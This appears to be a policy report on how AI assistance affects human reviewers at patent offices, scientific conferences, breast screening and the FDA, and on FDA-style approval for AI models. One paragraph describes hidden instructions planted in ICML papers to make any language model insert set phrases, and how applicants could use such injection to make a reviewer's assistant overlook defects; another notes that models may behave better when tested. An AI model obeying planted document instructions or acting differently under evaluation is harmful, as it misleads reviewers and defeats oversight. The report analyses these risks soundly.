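The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because today's language models are much better at recognising the same idea in different words. But applicants still write the text the tool reads, so they can try to mislead it.

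Newer work on patents does not yet show how AI help affects examiners' work. *Novel or Not?* (2026) introduces a benchmark of about 1,000 tasks in which AI agents search a large collection of patents and papers and write a report like an examiner's office action. The agents work alone, so their scores do not measure how well a person would do with their help. A trial registered by Autor (2025), *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, comes closer to measuring that. The researchers planned to give up to 350 patent lawyers drafting and critiquing tasks, with or without an AI tool, and to have raters score the work without knowing who had used it. They expected to finish by the end of 2025, but their registry entry lists no results. The US patent office's AI search pilot is no substitute for an experiment, because applicants volunteer for it and had filed only 169 petitions by April 2026,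 according to IPWatchdog's *The USPTO's AI Agenda* (2026).

### Two trials at scientific conferences

Machine learning conferences have a workload problem much like the patent office's. One of the largest, ICML, received 6,538 papers in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026. Reviewers read and score the papers, and senior researchers use the reviews to decide which to accept. Some reviewers have to serve because they submitted papers themselves.

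*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at another large conference, ICLR 2025, with a system that commented on the reviews themselves. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, the system, which combined five language models, pointed out vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. It did not suggest new criticisms, and reviewers could ignore its comments. The researchers randomly selected 22,467 reviews for this feedback and left 22,364 as a control group.

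Of the reviewers who received comments, 26.6 percent revised their reviews, compared with 9.4 percent in the control group. Reviews grew by an average of 21 words in the feedback group and 7 in the control group. Two researchers compared the old and new versions of 100 reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the new version in 89 cases. All 100 came from reviewers who had followed most of the advice, so the result does not apply to a typical review. The conference accepted 32.3 percent of papers in the feedback group and 30.8 percent in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

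Reviewers who submitted close to the deadline, and so had the least time, were less likely to revise their reviews in response to the AI comments. Processing a review cost about 50 cents, or roughly $11,000 for the whole trial. The comments added to reviewers' work and were not meant to save them time.

The following year, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule at ICML that gave reviewers limited use of language models. For 16,877 papers, the authors had agreed that reviewers could use the models to understand the paper and polish their writing, but not to judge the work. The conference randomly moved 1,686 of these papers to a complete ban. It accepted 27.0 percent of the papers under the ban and 26.5 percent of the others. Average scores were almost identical, at 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6. The sample was large enough to rule out a change of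 more than about three percentage points in the acceptance rate.

Reviews were about 7 percent longer when reviewers could use language models. The senior researchers who oversaw the reviewing also rated these reviews slightly higher, but adjusting for length halved the difference. A separate comparison of reviews of the same papers showed no difference in quality.

Many reviewers broke the rules. In an anonymous survey, 22.5 percent of those under the ban admitted using a language model, and 36.5 percent of those under the looser rule admitted using one in a forbidden way. Workload was a common reason. The trial is good evidence that a ban made little difference to decisions, but weaker evidence about the effect of using the models, because both groups used them.

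Neither trial measured whether the decisions were correct. Thakkar and colleagues note that when two committees judged the same papers at a conference in 2014, they disagreed on about a quarter of them. Many individual decisions could therefore change without affecting the acceptance rate. Planting a known flaw gives a better test. In an earlier experiment that Kim and colleagues describe, only one of 79 human reviews identified a planted flaw, while GPT-4 could find certain planted flaws. Human reviewers have room to improve, even if the help they have had so far has not changed overall results.

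ICML's organizers also demonstrated a way to manipulate an AI assistant. To catch reviewers who broke the ban, they hid instructions in the papers telling any language model to include two specific phrases in its output. About 1.5 percent of the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban triggered this check. An applicant could use the same trick to tell a reviewer's assistant to ignore a defect. That would be a much more direct attack than calling a spring by another name.

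### The Swedish breast-screening trial

The most favorable evidence comes from the MASAI trial of breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard reading or to reading with AI support. The AI system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The system also marked suspicious areas on the image, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

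| | With AI support | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues reported the 44 percent fall in readings. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, notes that the increase in cancers found, about 29 percent, is also statistically solid. Radiologists' hours may not have fallen by exactly 44 percent, because some images take longer to read than others, but the reduction in work was clearly large.

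Interval cancers are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, so they are the closest equivalent of false approvals. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) counted them for two years. They set out to show that AI support did not raise the rate by more than 20 percent, and they succeeded. The plausible range runs from 35 percent fewer interval cancers to 18 percent more. There were 82 cases with AI support and 93 without, a difference that could be due to chance, although Lund University announced "Fewer missed cancer cases".

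The share of cancers found rose partly because screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women. Only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared before the next round. Even if these interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, the extra detections would have raised the share from 74 to 78 percent. Some of the extra cancers would probably have appeared later, and finding them early may help. Others might never have caused harm. Radiologists with AI support found 68 in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue, compared with 45 under standard reading. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary treatment.

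Sorting can also assign a dangerous case to lighter review. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares the software version from MASAI with a newer one on past mammograms. Both gave the top score to only about 45 percent of interval cancers, so under MASAI's rule a single radiologist would have read the rest. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, compared with 87.1 percent for the older one. An agency that updates its sorting tool would therefore need to recheck which cases receive less attention.

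Other randomised trials support the idea that AI can direct attention usefully. Sánchez describes a colonoscopy trial with 685 patients. Doctors found an adenoma in 54.8 percent of patients when software highlighted possible growths during the procedure, compared with 40.4 percent without it. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reports a trial of 15,965 hospital patients in which AI read heart tracings and warned doctors about patients at high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6 percent of patients in the warning group died, compared with 4.3 percent of the others.

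### When the AI is wrong

A trial like MASAI measures the combined effect of good and bad AI advice. Researchers have to supply bad advice deliberately to measure its effect separately. Dratsch and colleagues, whose experiment Sánchez reviews, asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which encouraged the radiologists to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

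When the AI's suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80 percent of mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced got 19.8 percent right, the middle group 24.8 percent and the most experienced 45.5 percent. This is strong evidence of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. The experiment probably exaggerates the danger in practice, because the AI was wrong in 12 of 40 cases, a very high rate, and no patient depended on the answers. It also compared correct suggestions with wrong ones, so it does not show how the radiologists would have done without AI.

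An AI system can also mislead people by failing to flag something. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Among cancers that the AI had failed to mark, they found a median of 71 percent unaided but only 39 percent with the AI. The study is small, but it allows a rough calculation of when such help is worthwhile. If the AI misses 10 percent of cancers and readers' detection rate for those falls by 32 points, the rate for the other 90 percent must rise by at least 3.6 points for readers to find as many cancers overall as they would unaided. If the AI misses 30 percent, the rate for the rest must rise by almost 14 points.

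Training does not reliably prevent the problem. In another experiment in Sánchez's review, 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training received advice from a language model, and researchers had planted serious errors in some of it. Physicians who received the errors reasoned less accurately than the others. The training may still have helped, since there was no untrained group for comparison. In a further experiment, the same wrong advice did similar harm whether it was attributed to an AI system or to a human expert. Some of what people call automation bias may therefore be a general tendency to trust confident advice.

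Showing reviewers the AI's reasoning may not help much either. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors made a diagnosis, saw a model's answer and tried again, then saw the model's reasoning and tried a third time. When the answer was misleading, their second attempts often failed to improve or got worse, and seeing the reasoning did not reduce this effect. The estimate is extremely imprecise, but the finding is plausible because a fluent argument can make a wrong answer more convincing.

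### Adding time pressure

Few experiments vary both AI help and time pressure, the combination that matters most to a busy agency. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with predictions from a real AI system. Each time, they worked on half of the images under a time limit.

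AI support made the estimates more accurate overall and reduced the damage from time pressure. But in about 7 percent of assessments, an expert switched from a right answer to a wrong one after seeing a wrong AI prediction. An answer counted as right if it was on the correct side of 25 percent, the minimum for a type of DNA test.

A standard measure of such influence is the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{AI's estimate} - \text{first estimate}}$$

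A weight of 0 means that the expert ignored the AI, and a weight of 1 means that the expert adopted its answer. Suppose the true figure is 20 percent, and an expert first estimates 20, sees an AI prediction of 40 and settles on 30. The weight is only 0.5, but the expert's answer has moved above the 25 percent line. In a yes-or-no approval decision, partly trusting a wrong recommendation can therefore do as much harm as trusting it completely.

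Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's prediction influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own earlier estimate, and that this influence grew under time pressure. Time pressure did not make experts abandon correct answers more often, but when they did, their errors were larger. The same group had also found in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) that pathologists relied more on AI advice under time pressure, whether or not it agreed with their own view.

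The experiment is too small to show that time pressure has no effect on how often people give in to bad advice. Seven percent of 560 assessments is about 39 reversals, roughly 20 with the time limit and 20 without, so the experiment could easily miss an increase of a third. Some of the reversals may be ordinary inconsistency, because nobody repeated the task without AI. Having a few seconds less to assess an image is also very different from having ten hours less to examine a patent.

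### Why the results differ

AI help has worked best when the system directs a person's attention to something they can easily check. A radiologist can look at a marked spot and decide whether it is a tumor. A diagnosis or a recommendation to approve is much harder to check, because checking it properly means repeating most of the reasoning.

In a trial with 50 physicians, those with access to GPT-4 scored a median of 76 percent on difficult written cases, and those without it scored 74 percent. The physicians with access took 519 seconds per case and the others took 565, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. Neither difference was statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent, so the physicians who had access to it must have rejected or failed to obtain much useful advice. Sánchez suggests that they could not tell when to trust it, but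 the trial did not test this. GPT-4 is far behind current models. Later trials have had somewhat better results, particularly when doctors received training or the software fitted into their normal way of working, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*.

The order of work probably matters too. A reviewer who forms a view before seeing the AI's opinion at least has something to compare it with. The ICLR reviewers worked this way, although the blood-disease experiment shows that forming a view first offers limited protection. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a stricter version, used in the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. Cases with a high AI score then went to a joint discussion, even if neither radiologist had flagged them.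 This method found more cancers than ordinary double reading, but it did not reduce the number of readings. An agency may have to choose between using AI to catch more errors and using it to cut work.

People also need to find out when the AI was wrong. Cancer screeners learn of many of their mistakes within two years from interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a commercial system for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone independently tested it. When researchers checked 38,455 hospital stays, they found that the system had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that 88 percent of its alerts were false. Doctors who saw one alert at a time had no way to notice these error rates. Patent examiners also seldom learn that a patent they granted was invalid.

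Long use of AI help may weaken a reviewer's own skills. In four Polish clinics, doctors working without AI found adenomas in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The study compared two three-month periods and was not a randomised trial, so the patients may have differed. If the effect is real, an agency that loses access to its AI tool could be worse off than before it had one.

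How managers use the time an AI tool saves may matter as much as the tool itself. In the search model, an examiner with 23.4 hours misses 31 percent of defects. Suppose an AI tool doubles the rate at which the examiner finds them. With the same hours, the examiner would miss 10 percent. If the office cut the hours by 44 percent, matching the reduction in readings in MASAI, the examiner would miss 27 percent. If it halved the hours, the examiner would miss 31 percent again, and the whole benefit would be lower spending or a smaller backlog.

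An office could also use AI only to decide where examiners spend their time. Suppose it gave 35.1 hours to the riskier half of applications and 11.7 to the rest, keeping the total the same. If the AI put 80 percent of the unfit applications in the riskier half, examiners would miss 25 percent of defects instead of 31. If it put fewer than about 64 percent there, giving every application equal time would work better. MASAI used a rule of this kind but also reduced the total work. In an announcement of the results, quoted by AJMC, Gommers said that easing radiologists' workloads could let them focus on other clinical tasks, which might shorten patients' waits. None of these experiments randomly varied how the saved time was used.

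### Missing experiments

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned AI help to patent examiners, drug reviewers or testers of AI models and then checked whether their approval decisions were right. The medical trials involve images or cases that take seconds or minutes to assess, whereas an approval review can last weeks. Unlike a patient being screened for a tumor, a company seeking approval may have a strong incentive to hide weaknesses. An AI assistant may also overlook the same flaws as the model under review, a problem with no close parallel in mammography.

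Researchers could test whether AI help makes up for reduced review time. They could train several AI models with known dangerous abilities or holes in their safeguards, and mix them with models that have no planted flaw. They could then randomly assign teams of testers to work with or without AI help, and with either the full review time or half of it. For each team, they would count the flaws it missed and the models without planted flaws that it wrongly rejected.

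## AI tools in use at patent and drug agencies

The FDA and the US patent office gave their staff AI tools without waiting for such a trial. Most of the public evidence about the results comes from officials' announcements and anonymous complaints, and the few published numbers are little help in judging whether decisions got better or worse.

### Elsa at the FDA

In June 2025 the FDA launched Elsa, a large language model assistant that helps staff read, write and summarise. In its announcement, the FDA said employees could use Elsa to summarise reports of side effects, compare drug labels and write computer code, and that it was already speeding up reviews of trial protocols. The evidence was an anecdote from Makary, then the commissioner, who said a reviewer had told him that a job of two to three days now took six minutes, as Al-Faruque reports in *FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response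 from some staff* (2025).

Even if the anecdote is accurate, it describes one task in a long process. Reviewing an application for a new molecular entity or biologic takes an average of 7,849 staff hours, according to the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025. Three working days are 24 hours, or 0.3 percent of that. Elsa would have to eliminate about 33 such tasks to cut the staff hours by a tenth.

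Staff who spoke to Al-Faruque anonymously had mixed experiences with Elsa. One reviewer uploaded test reports, asked it questions about them, checked the answers and found only two minor mistakes. Two senior officials asked Elsa who ran the agency, and it named a previous commissioner because its information ended in April 2024. Elsa seemed more reliable when users gave it the relevant document.

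In July 2025, three employees told CNN that Elsa had cited studies that did not exist or misrepresented real ones, according to Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* (2025). One of CNN's sources said, "Anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable." An employee also complained of wasting time on the extra vigilance Elsa required, Futurism reports. CNN interviewed only six current and former employees, and three of them had found Elsa helpful for work such as meeting notes, according to Gizmodo's *FDA's New Drug Approval AI Is Generating Fake Studies*. Six interviews are too few to establish an error rate, but the complaint about double-checking is worrying because the staff with the least time to check Elsa's output have the most reason to use it.

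The health department replied that CNN had taken the agency's information out of context and relied on some people who had never used the current version. Makary said he had not heard those concerns, and that staff did not have to use Elsa. Jeremy Walsh, then the agency's head of AI, had already told RAPS (2025) that Elsa could not invent things when it worked from a library of documents and had to cite them, though it could in ordinary use.

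Mandatory citations should make invented studies rarer and easier to catch. They do much less about the other complaint, that Elsa misrepresents real research, because a summary can cite a real document and still misstate its findings, and the reviewer has to open the document to check.

In December 2025 the FDA added AI agents, which can carry out multi-step tasks, including parts of pre-market review and checking completed reviews. These were also optional. By then more than 70 percent of staff had used Elsa, according to the agency's own data. In May 2026 the agency launched Elsa 4.0 and began connecting it to HALO, a platform that combines more than 40 of the agency's data sources. Staff no longer have to upload each document.

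At some point the FDA also replaced the underlying model, Anthropic's Claude, with Google's Gemini, as Athni notes in *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* (2026). The complaints of July 2025 and the early successes are therefore weak evidence about the present tool. Athni also warns that a mistake in retrieving data from a shared platform can spread through several stages of a review. If ten reviewers rely on the same faulty summary, their agreement is no stronger evidence than one reviewer's opinion.

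### How much time checking takes back

FDA officials said at a conference in May 2026 that staff used to spend about half their time gathering the information they needed for a review (Turow, *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting*, 2026). Even if AI gathered all of it instantly and perfectly, a review would still take roughly half as long as before.

The time saved depends on how long people take to check the results. The FDA says its experts verify all of Elsa's inputs, analysis and output. If gathering information by hand takes half of a review, and checking takes a fifth as long as gathering, the whole review becomes 40 percent shorter. If checking takes nine-tenths as long, the saving is 5 percent. The FDA has an incentive to describe the checking as thorough and the savings as large, but thorough checking makes large savings difficult.

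Steven Musser, an FDA official who spoke at the conference, said an AI tool may report that 100 papers found a substance dangerous and three found it safe, without considering the quality of the studies. Three careful trials can outweigh 100 poor ones, so a reviewer who accepts the count may reach the wrong conclusion even if every citation is correct. Turow adds that the answers can change from one query to the next. A reviewer who asks only once will not see that variation.

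The one accuracy figure officials gave, 98 percent, was for blacking out confidential information in documents that the agency releases to the public. It does not measure how often Elsa misses a safety problem. The FDA also has an automated system, REN Bench, that checks the output of language models against the agency's own data. REN Bench scores for each version of Elsa, broken down by task, would be much more useful than the number of people who use the tool.

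The FDA is also using AI to pick low-risk facilities for one-day inspections, in a pilot programme announced on 6 May 2026. As in the Swedish breast-screening trial, this could free time for harder cases, but a dangerous factory wrongly rated low-risk would get a lighter inspection. The FDA could measure that risk by fully inspecting a random sample of the facilities rated low-risk.

### No clear effect on drug reviews yet

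The FDA's figures on review hours cannot yet show whether Elsa saves time. The average for new molecular entities and biologics rose from 7,718 hours to 7,849 between the fiscal 2024 and 2025 reports, and the average for other drugs rose from 2,869 to 2,922. But each average covers three years, and staff had Elsa for only about four of the latest 36 months. The FDA also divides the hours by the number of applications submitted, so a fall in submissions can raise the average even if no review takes longer.

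The FDA could run a better test of whether Elsa saves time, because everyone in its drug centre has to report their hours. It could give each new feature to randomly chosen review teams a few months before the other teams. Simply comparing staff who use Elsa with those who don't would be misleading, since enthusiasts may work differently anyway. The FDA would also need independent reviewers to recheck some of the decisions, because a fall in hours could mean that people were reading less.

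Record approval times cannot replace such a test. In April 2026, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said the FDA had approved two cancer drugs in 45 and 55 days under its priority voucher program, which aims to use AI to shorten the initial check of an application. FactCheck.org's *RFK Jr.'s Muddled Claims on Drug Approval Speed* points out that one was a new use for an approved drug and the other combined two approved drugs. Approval of the first, zongertinib, took 235 days from submission when the drug was new and 104 days for the new use. Aaron Kesselheim, who studies drug regulation at Harvard, told FactCheck.org there was "no evidence" of any major change in approval speeds yet.

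Tala Fakhouri, a former FDA official who worked on AI policy, told PharmaVoice that the agency is still not transparent about which parts of a review involve AI, although she doubts that AI makes final decisions. Makary, Walsh and the acting chief information officer have left, and Fakhouri said it was unclear who now leads the agency-wide work.

### Search tools at the patent office

Patent examiners have a similarity search that ranks documents by how closely they resemble an application. The patent office has since piloted an AI search that runs before an examiner sees the case. In the pilot, which opened on 20 October 2025, applicants received a list of up to ten relevant documents ranked by an AI tool, according to Morgan Lewis's *USPTO Announces Automated Search Pilot Program* (2025).

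Showing applicants the list early could reduce examiners' work without shortening reviews. An applicant who learns that an old patent covers the invention can narrow the claims or give up before an examiner starts work. But the list could also help applicants reword their claims to get around the documents on it, while other damaging documents go unfound. Examiners may also have more to read. Ten documents at half an hour each would take five hours, more than a fifth of the time a senior examiner gets for an application in artificial intelligence. That reading is worthwhile if the list replaces a poorer search, but examiners may be tempted to search no further.

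The USPTO's AI-driven prior art search pilot is unlikely to show much about the tool's effectiveness. The office wanted at least 3,200 applications, twice its original target, and waived the petition fee to attract them. By mid-April 2026 it had granted only 76 petitions, according to Nixon Peabody's *USPTO extends AI-driven prior art search pilot and waives petition fee* (2026). The USPTO (2026) kept the pilot open until June to learn more about how well it works, and has since closed it to new petitions. With 76 applications, a change of ten percentage points in the patent grant rate could easily be due to chance.

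In October 2026 Barry Schindler, the acting commissioner for patents, said AI agents could help examiners shorten the process to one year, because they could "pick up the phone and have conversations", according to Graham's *USPTO looks to AI agents to ease examiner workloads* (2026). In October 2025, however, the office introduced a limit of one paid hour for interviewing an applicant, so examiners can spend the time they save on longer conversations only if their supervisors approve.

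The office raised its minimum production standard in the same month it opened the search pilot. There is no evidence that it did so because of AI, and few applications went through the pilot. But for examiners who had worked at the old minimum, any time new tools saved would first go towards meeting the higher target.

In November 2026, GAO warned in *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office* that efforts to reduce the backlog put examiner retention and examination quality at risk. According to MLex's *GAO says USPTO backlog reduction efforts threaten quality, examiner retention*, GAO found that workloads had increased and that this may have led more examiners to leave. Departures would also make the AI tools less useful, because new examiners will know less about their technical field. In Choudhury and colleagues' experiment, people needed that knowledge to correct for what the search tool missed.

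Some of the work has also moved to a later stage. Law360's *USPTO Is Seeing A Rise In Continued Examination Requests* reports that these requests have "ballooned", partly because the office has worked through so many new applications. An examiner who sends out more first decisions gets more replies. If AI speeds up only the first search, the backlog of unexamined applications may shrink while the backlog of replies grows.

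### When applications become cheaper to write

Applicants can use AI too, and patent applications seem especially likely to increase as a result, because most of the cost of getting a patent goes to lawyers. Software that halved the legal bill could attract many more applications than a discount on the office's fees would.

There is little good evidence on how many patent applications people now draft with AI, but the backlog shows no sign of a surge so far. It fell between January 2025 and April 2026, so examiners were starting on applications faster than new ones arrived. However, bonuses and staff transfers helped them do so and could have hidden a moderate rise in filings. The number of applications also doesn't reflect any growth in their length. An AI tool can add claims at almost no cost to the applicant, and the examiner normally gets no extra hours to read them.

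Companies can't as easily file more drug applications, because each one still requires clinical trials and a fee of several million dollars. But each application may contain more data. The FDA is testing clinical trials that send it results as they happen, including an Amgen trial in lung cancer, according to Clinical Research News' *Insider Views on the FDA's Evolving Relationship with AI* (2026). Reviewers could spot a danger sooner, but they would have to monitor preliminary results as they arrive as well as read the final report.

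Turow reports that companies have also begun running their submissions through AI before they file. This should remove some real gaps and save a round of questions. But reviewers who used to treat a sloppy file as a sign of a careless company will lose that clue, because careless companies will submit tidy files too.

Submissions to scientific conferences can quickly outgrow the supply of reviewers. ICML received 3.8 times as many papers in 2026 as in 2023, an increase of about 56 percent a year. Some of that growth comes from the boom in AI research rather than from AI writing, but the figures don't show how much. Reviewers responded partly by using AI themselves, sometimes against the conference's rules. If an agency bans an AI tool without reducing the workload, its reviewers might also use the tool despite the ban.

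Software security has a more extreme imbalance between finding problems and dealing with them. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of software flaws its models have found. The security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more sent to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026). About 4 percent of the total were marked fixed. Some of the rest may be recent, unimportant or fixed without an update to the ledger. Still, someone has to confirm each flaw, write a repair and check that it breaks nothing else. A tool that lists possible defects in a patent or drug application would create similar work for reviewers.

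Codreanu and colleagues (September 2026) found a milder version of this in *AI in Science*, a survey of 637 British and American scientists. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, yet about 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and only 25 percent said it had shrunk. These are the scientists' own estimates. Unlike a delay in testing a hypothesis, a delay in reviewing an application for a useful drug harms people.

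### Whether reviewers keep the time

The search model gives a rough estimate of how fast a tool must improve to keep up with submissions. In the earlier example, examiners have 23.4 hours per application. Suppose the office has a fixed number of staff and shortens reviews when submissions rise to keep the backlog from growing.

| Examiners' search speed | Applications | Defects missed | False approvals |
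|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 100 | 31% | 12 |
| Doubled by AI | 100 | 10% | 4 |
| Doubled by AI | 150 | 21% | 13 |
| Doubled by AI | 200 | 31% | 25 |
| Doubled by AI | 300 | 46% | 55 |

If submissions grow by half, doubling the search speed no longer reduces the number of false approvals, because examiners miss a smaller share of defects but have more unfit applications to catch. If submissions double, examiners would have to search at about 3.2 times their original speed to keep false approvals at 12. At ICML's rate of growth, submissions would rise by half in about 11 months. Patent filings have grown much more slowly, so the office could still benefit substantially if it keeps examiners' hours unchanged.

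Budget cuts can reduce reviewers' time even if submissions stay flat. The proposed user-fee terms for 2028 to 2032 would cut the FDA's base revenue by about $56 million to account for savings from administrative efficiencies, according to Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026). At the program's average cost of $236,465 per employee, that amount would pay for about 237 people. The law firm does not connect these savings with AI, and some may not involve staff. The terms would also set aside money to restore staffing to its 2025 level.

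From fiscal year 2030, the FDA could lower the fees further if an outside assessment found that the agency had become more efficient. Companies would then benefit from any time that AI saved, and the agency would have a reason not to measure the savings too carefully. An agreement could instead let reviewers keep the saved hours until independent checks of a random sample of decisions showed that errors had fallen.

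## How far patents and drugs resemble AI models

People who want governments to approve AI models before release often cite the FDA as their example. Shibu's *The 'Godfather of AI' Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called for such a system in October 2026. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, had earlier said the administration was considering safety approval for advanced models, "just like an FDA drug", according to the essay *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*. In July the departing White House adviser Sriram Krishnan ruled out formal licensing, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026).

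The evidence on patents and drugs can support a forecast for AI only where reviewers would do similar work under similar rules.

### What drug approval relies on

Carpenter and Ezell argue that mandatory testing and a regulator's power to refuse a product strengthen each other. Companies run the trials the FDA asks for because they can't sell the drug without them. The FDA also wants stronger evidence than most companies would otherwise gather, so companies test more. A company that will need approval for its next drug also has a reason to keep the agency's trust.

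These powers work because drug regulation meets several conditions, some of which took decades to develop. A molecule is the same in every trial and every pill, so the FDA knows what it is reviewing. Companies must register a drug before testing it on people, which makes secret trials difficult. Selling an unapproved drug is also difficult, because insurers generally pay only for recognised treatments. The FDA also knows most of what can go wrong. Researchers have studied liver damage from drugs for decades, for example, and have standard ways to estimate how likely and how severe it will be.

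### Where AI models fit badly

An AI model is harder to define as a product. Its developer or a customer can fine-tune it (train it further on new data) or connect it to software that lets it do things it could not do alone. Either change can create a danger that testers never saw. Reviewing every change would make the caseload enormous, but reviewing only new models would let a company submit one version and sell something quite different.

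A regulator might compromise by checking only what has changed since the last approved version. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) describes a risk of this approach in medical devices, many of which the FDA clears because they resemble one already on sale. After several generations, a new device can differ greatly from the original. An AI regulator could likewise approve ten small updates that it would have rejected as a single large one.

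An AI model can also be dangerous before release. Few people would steal a failed drug to do harm, but a thief who copies an unreleased model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can run the model. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether developers should also need approval for large training runs or data centres, which would require reviewers to judge a model that does not yet exist.

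AI models differ most from patents and drugs in what reviewers know about possible harms. In Knightian uncertainty, as economists use the term, people can list the possible events but can't assign probabilities to them. With AI, reviewers may not even be able to complete the list. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, with stress tests of financial institutions. The stress tests run before the 2008 crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices, and spending more hours on the same scenarios would not have helped. An AI model may also behave better during a test than in ordinary use, which a drug cannot do.

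Harm from AI can also spread more widely. A bad drug mostly injures the people who take it, whereas a dangerous model could harm people who have never used it, even in countries that refused to approve it. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that common international rules matter more for AI than for medicines. They worry that developers will move to countries with weaker rules. Drug regulation offers some reassurance, because European regulators once accepted weaker evidence than the FDA but later moved towards the American standard.

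Carpenter and Ezell see two main obstacles to approval of AI models, enforcing the rules and the lack of established warning signs of catastrophic harm, but they do not conclude that approval is impossible. They suggest that governments learn from lighter measures, such as registration and incident reports, while researchers develop standard tests. American drug regulation grew in this way. The 1906 law let the government remove products from sale, but companies did not need approval for most new drugs until the 1930s, or proof that they worked until 1962. This is a slow process to copy, and new powers often followed a disaster. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the worst AI harms might leave little opportunity to learn from them.

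### Approving the model or its uses

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, argues for an approval gate just before a developer makes a model widely available. It interviewed 20 experts and compared foundation models, the general-purpose models that companies build other products on, with the FDA's riskiest class of medical devices. A flaw in a foundation model can spread to thousands of products, and it may be too late to contain the flaw by the time the products' makers notice it. Developers would have to prove that a model is safe, since they know the most about it.

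The institute accepts that nobody yet has adequate standards for that proof. The gate would begin with disclosure and exploratory testing, and fixed thresholds would come later. Developers could first release a model to a small group of vetted users, as a drug company tests a new treatment on a few patients. The institute also wants mandatory industry fees and a budget comparable to those of other safety regulators. Britain's nuclear regulator, for example, has around 700 staff.

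The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) is more doubtful about reviewing base models. A drug company says what its product is for, so a reviewer can check whether a blood-pressure pill lowers blood pressure. A general-purpose model has no such claim to test, and no one can list all its uses in advance. The institute thinks FDA-style review suits specific applications better. For base models, it recommends mandatory documentation and suggests borrowing from how financial regulators handle system-wide risks.

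Which institute is right depends on the harm. If a hiring program discriminates, a reviewer can best detect it by examining the program and how the employer uses it. But a model's ability to write code for a cyberattack exists before anyone builds a product, and a criminal will not submit one for approval. The AI Now Institute's objection is therefore weaker for the dangers that government testers now study. Reviewing products rather than models would also create many more cases, as China's filing system shows.

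The AI Now Institute's point about benefits applies to both approaches. The FDA can approve a cancer drug with severe side effects because trials show that it prolongs life. An AI reviewer who tests only for dangers learns what harm a model might do but not what benefits people would lose if it were refused.

### The cost of delaying a general-purpose tool

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* focuses on the harm that refusal causes. It says the FDA approved the heart drug propranolol three years after Europe did, and cites estimates that delays to this and related drugs caused thousands of deaths a year. Delaying an AI model could do more harm, it argues, because the same model can help doctors, programmers and scientists. The essay also contrasts the 10 to 15 years a drug takes to develop with the 10 to 15 months an AI model typically remains current.

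That contrast overstates the problem, because most of those years go to research and trials, and a standard FDA review takes about one year. Speed still matters, because a 30-day review would use up 7 to 10 percent of a model's useful life, and a ten-month review would use up at least two-thirds.

While they wait, however, users still have the previous model, so they lose only what the new one adds. If every model waited 30 days, users would always be about 30 days behind. A patient with an otherwise untreatable disease may lose far more from a delay. Long or unpredictable delays would be more harmful, especially for people who need a new model to defend against attacks. A model's wide range of uses also increases the harm from a false approval, so it is not in itself a reason to approve faster.

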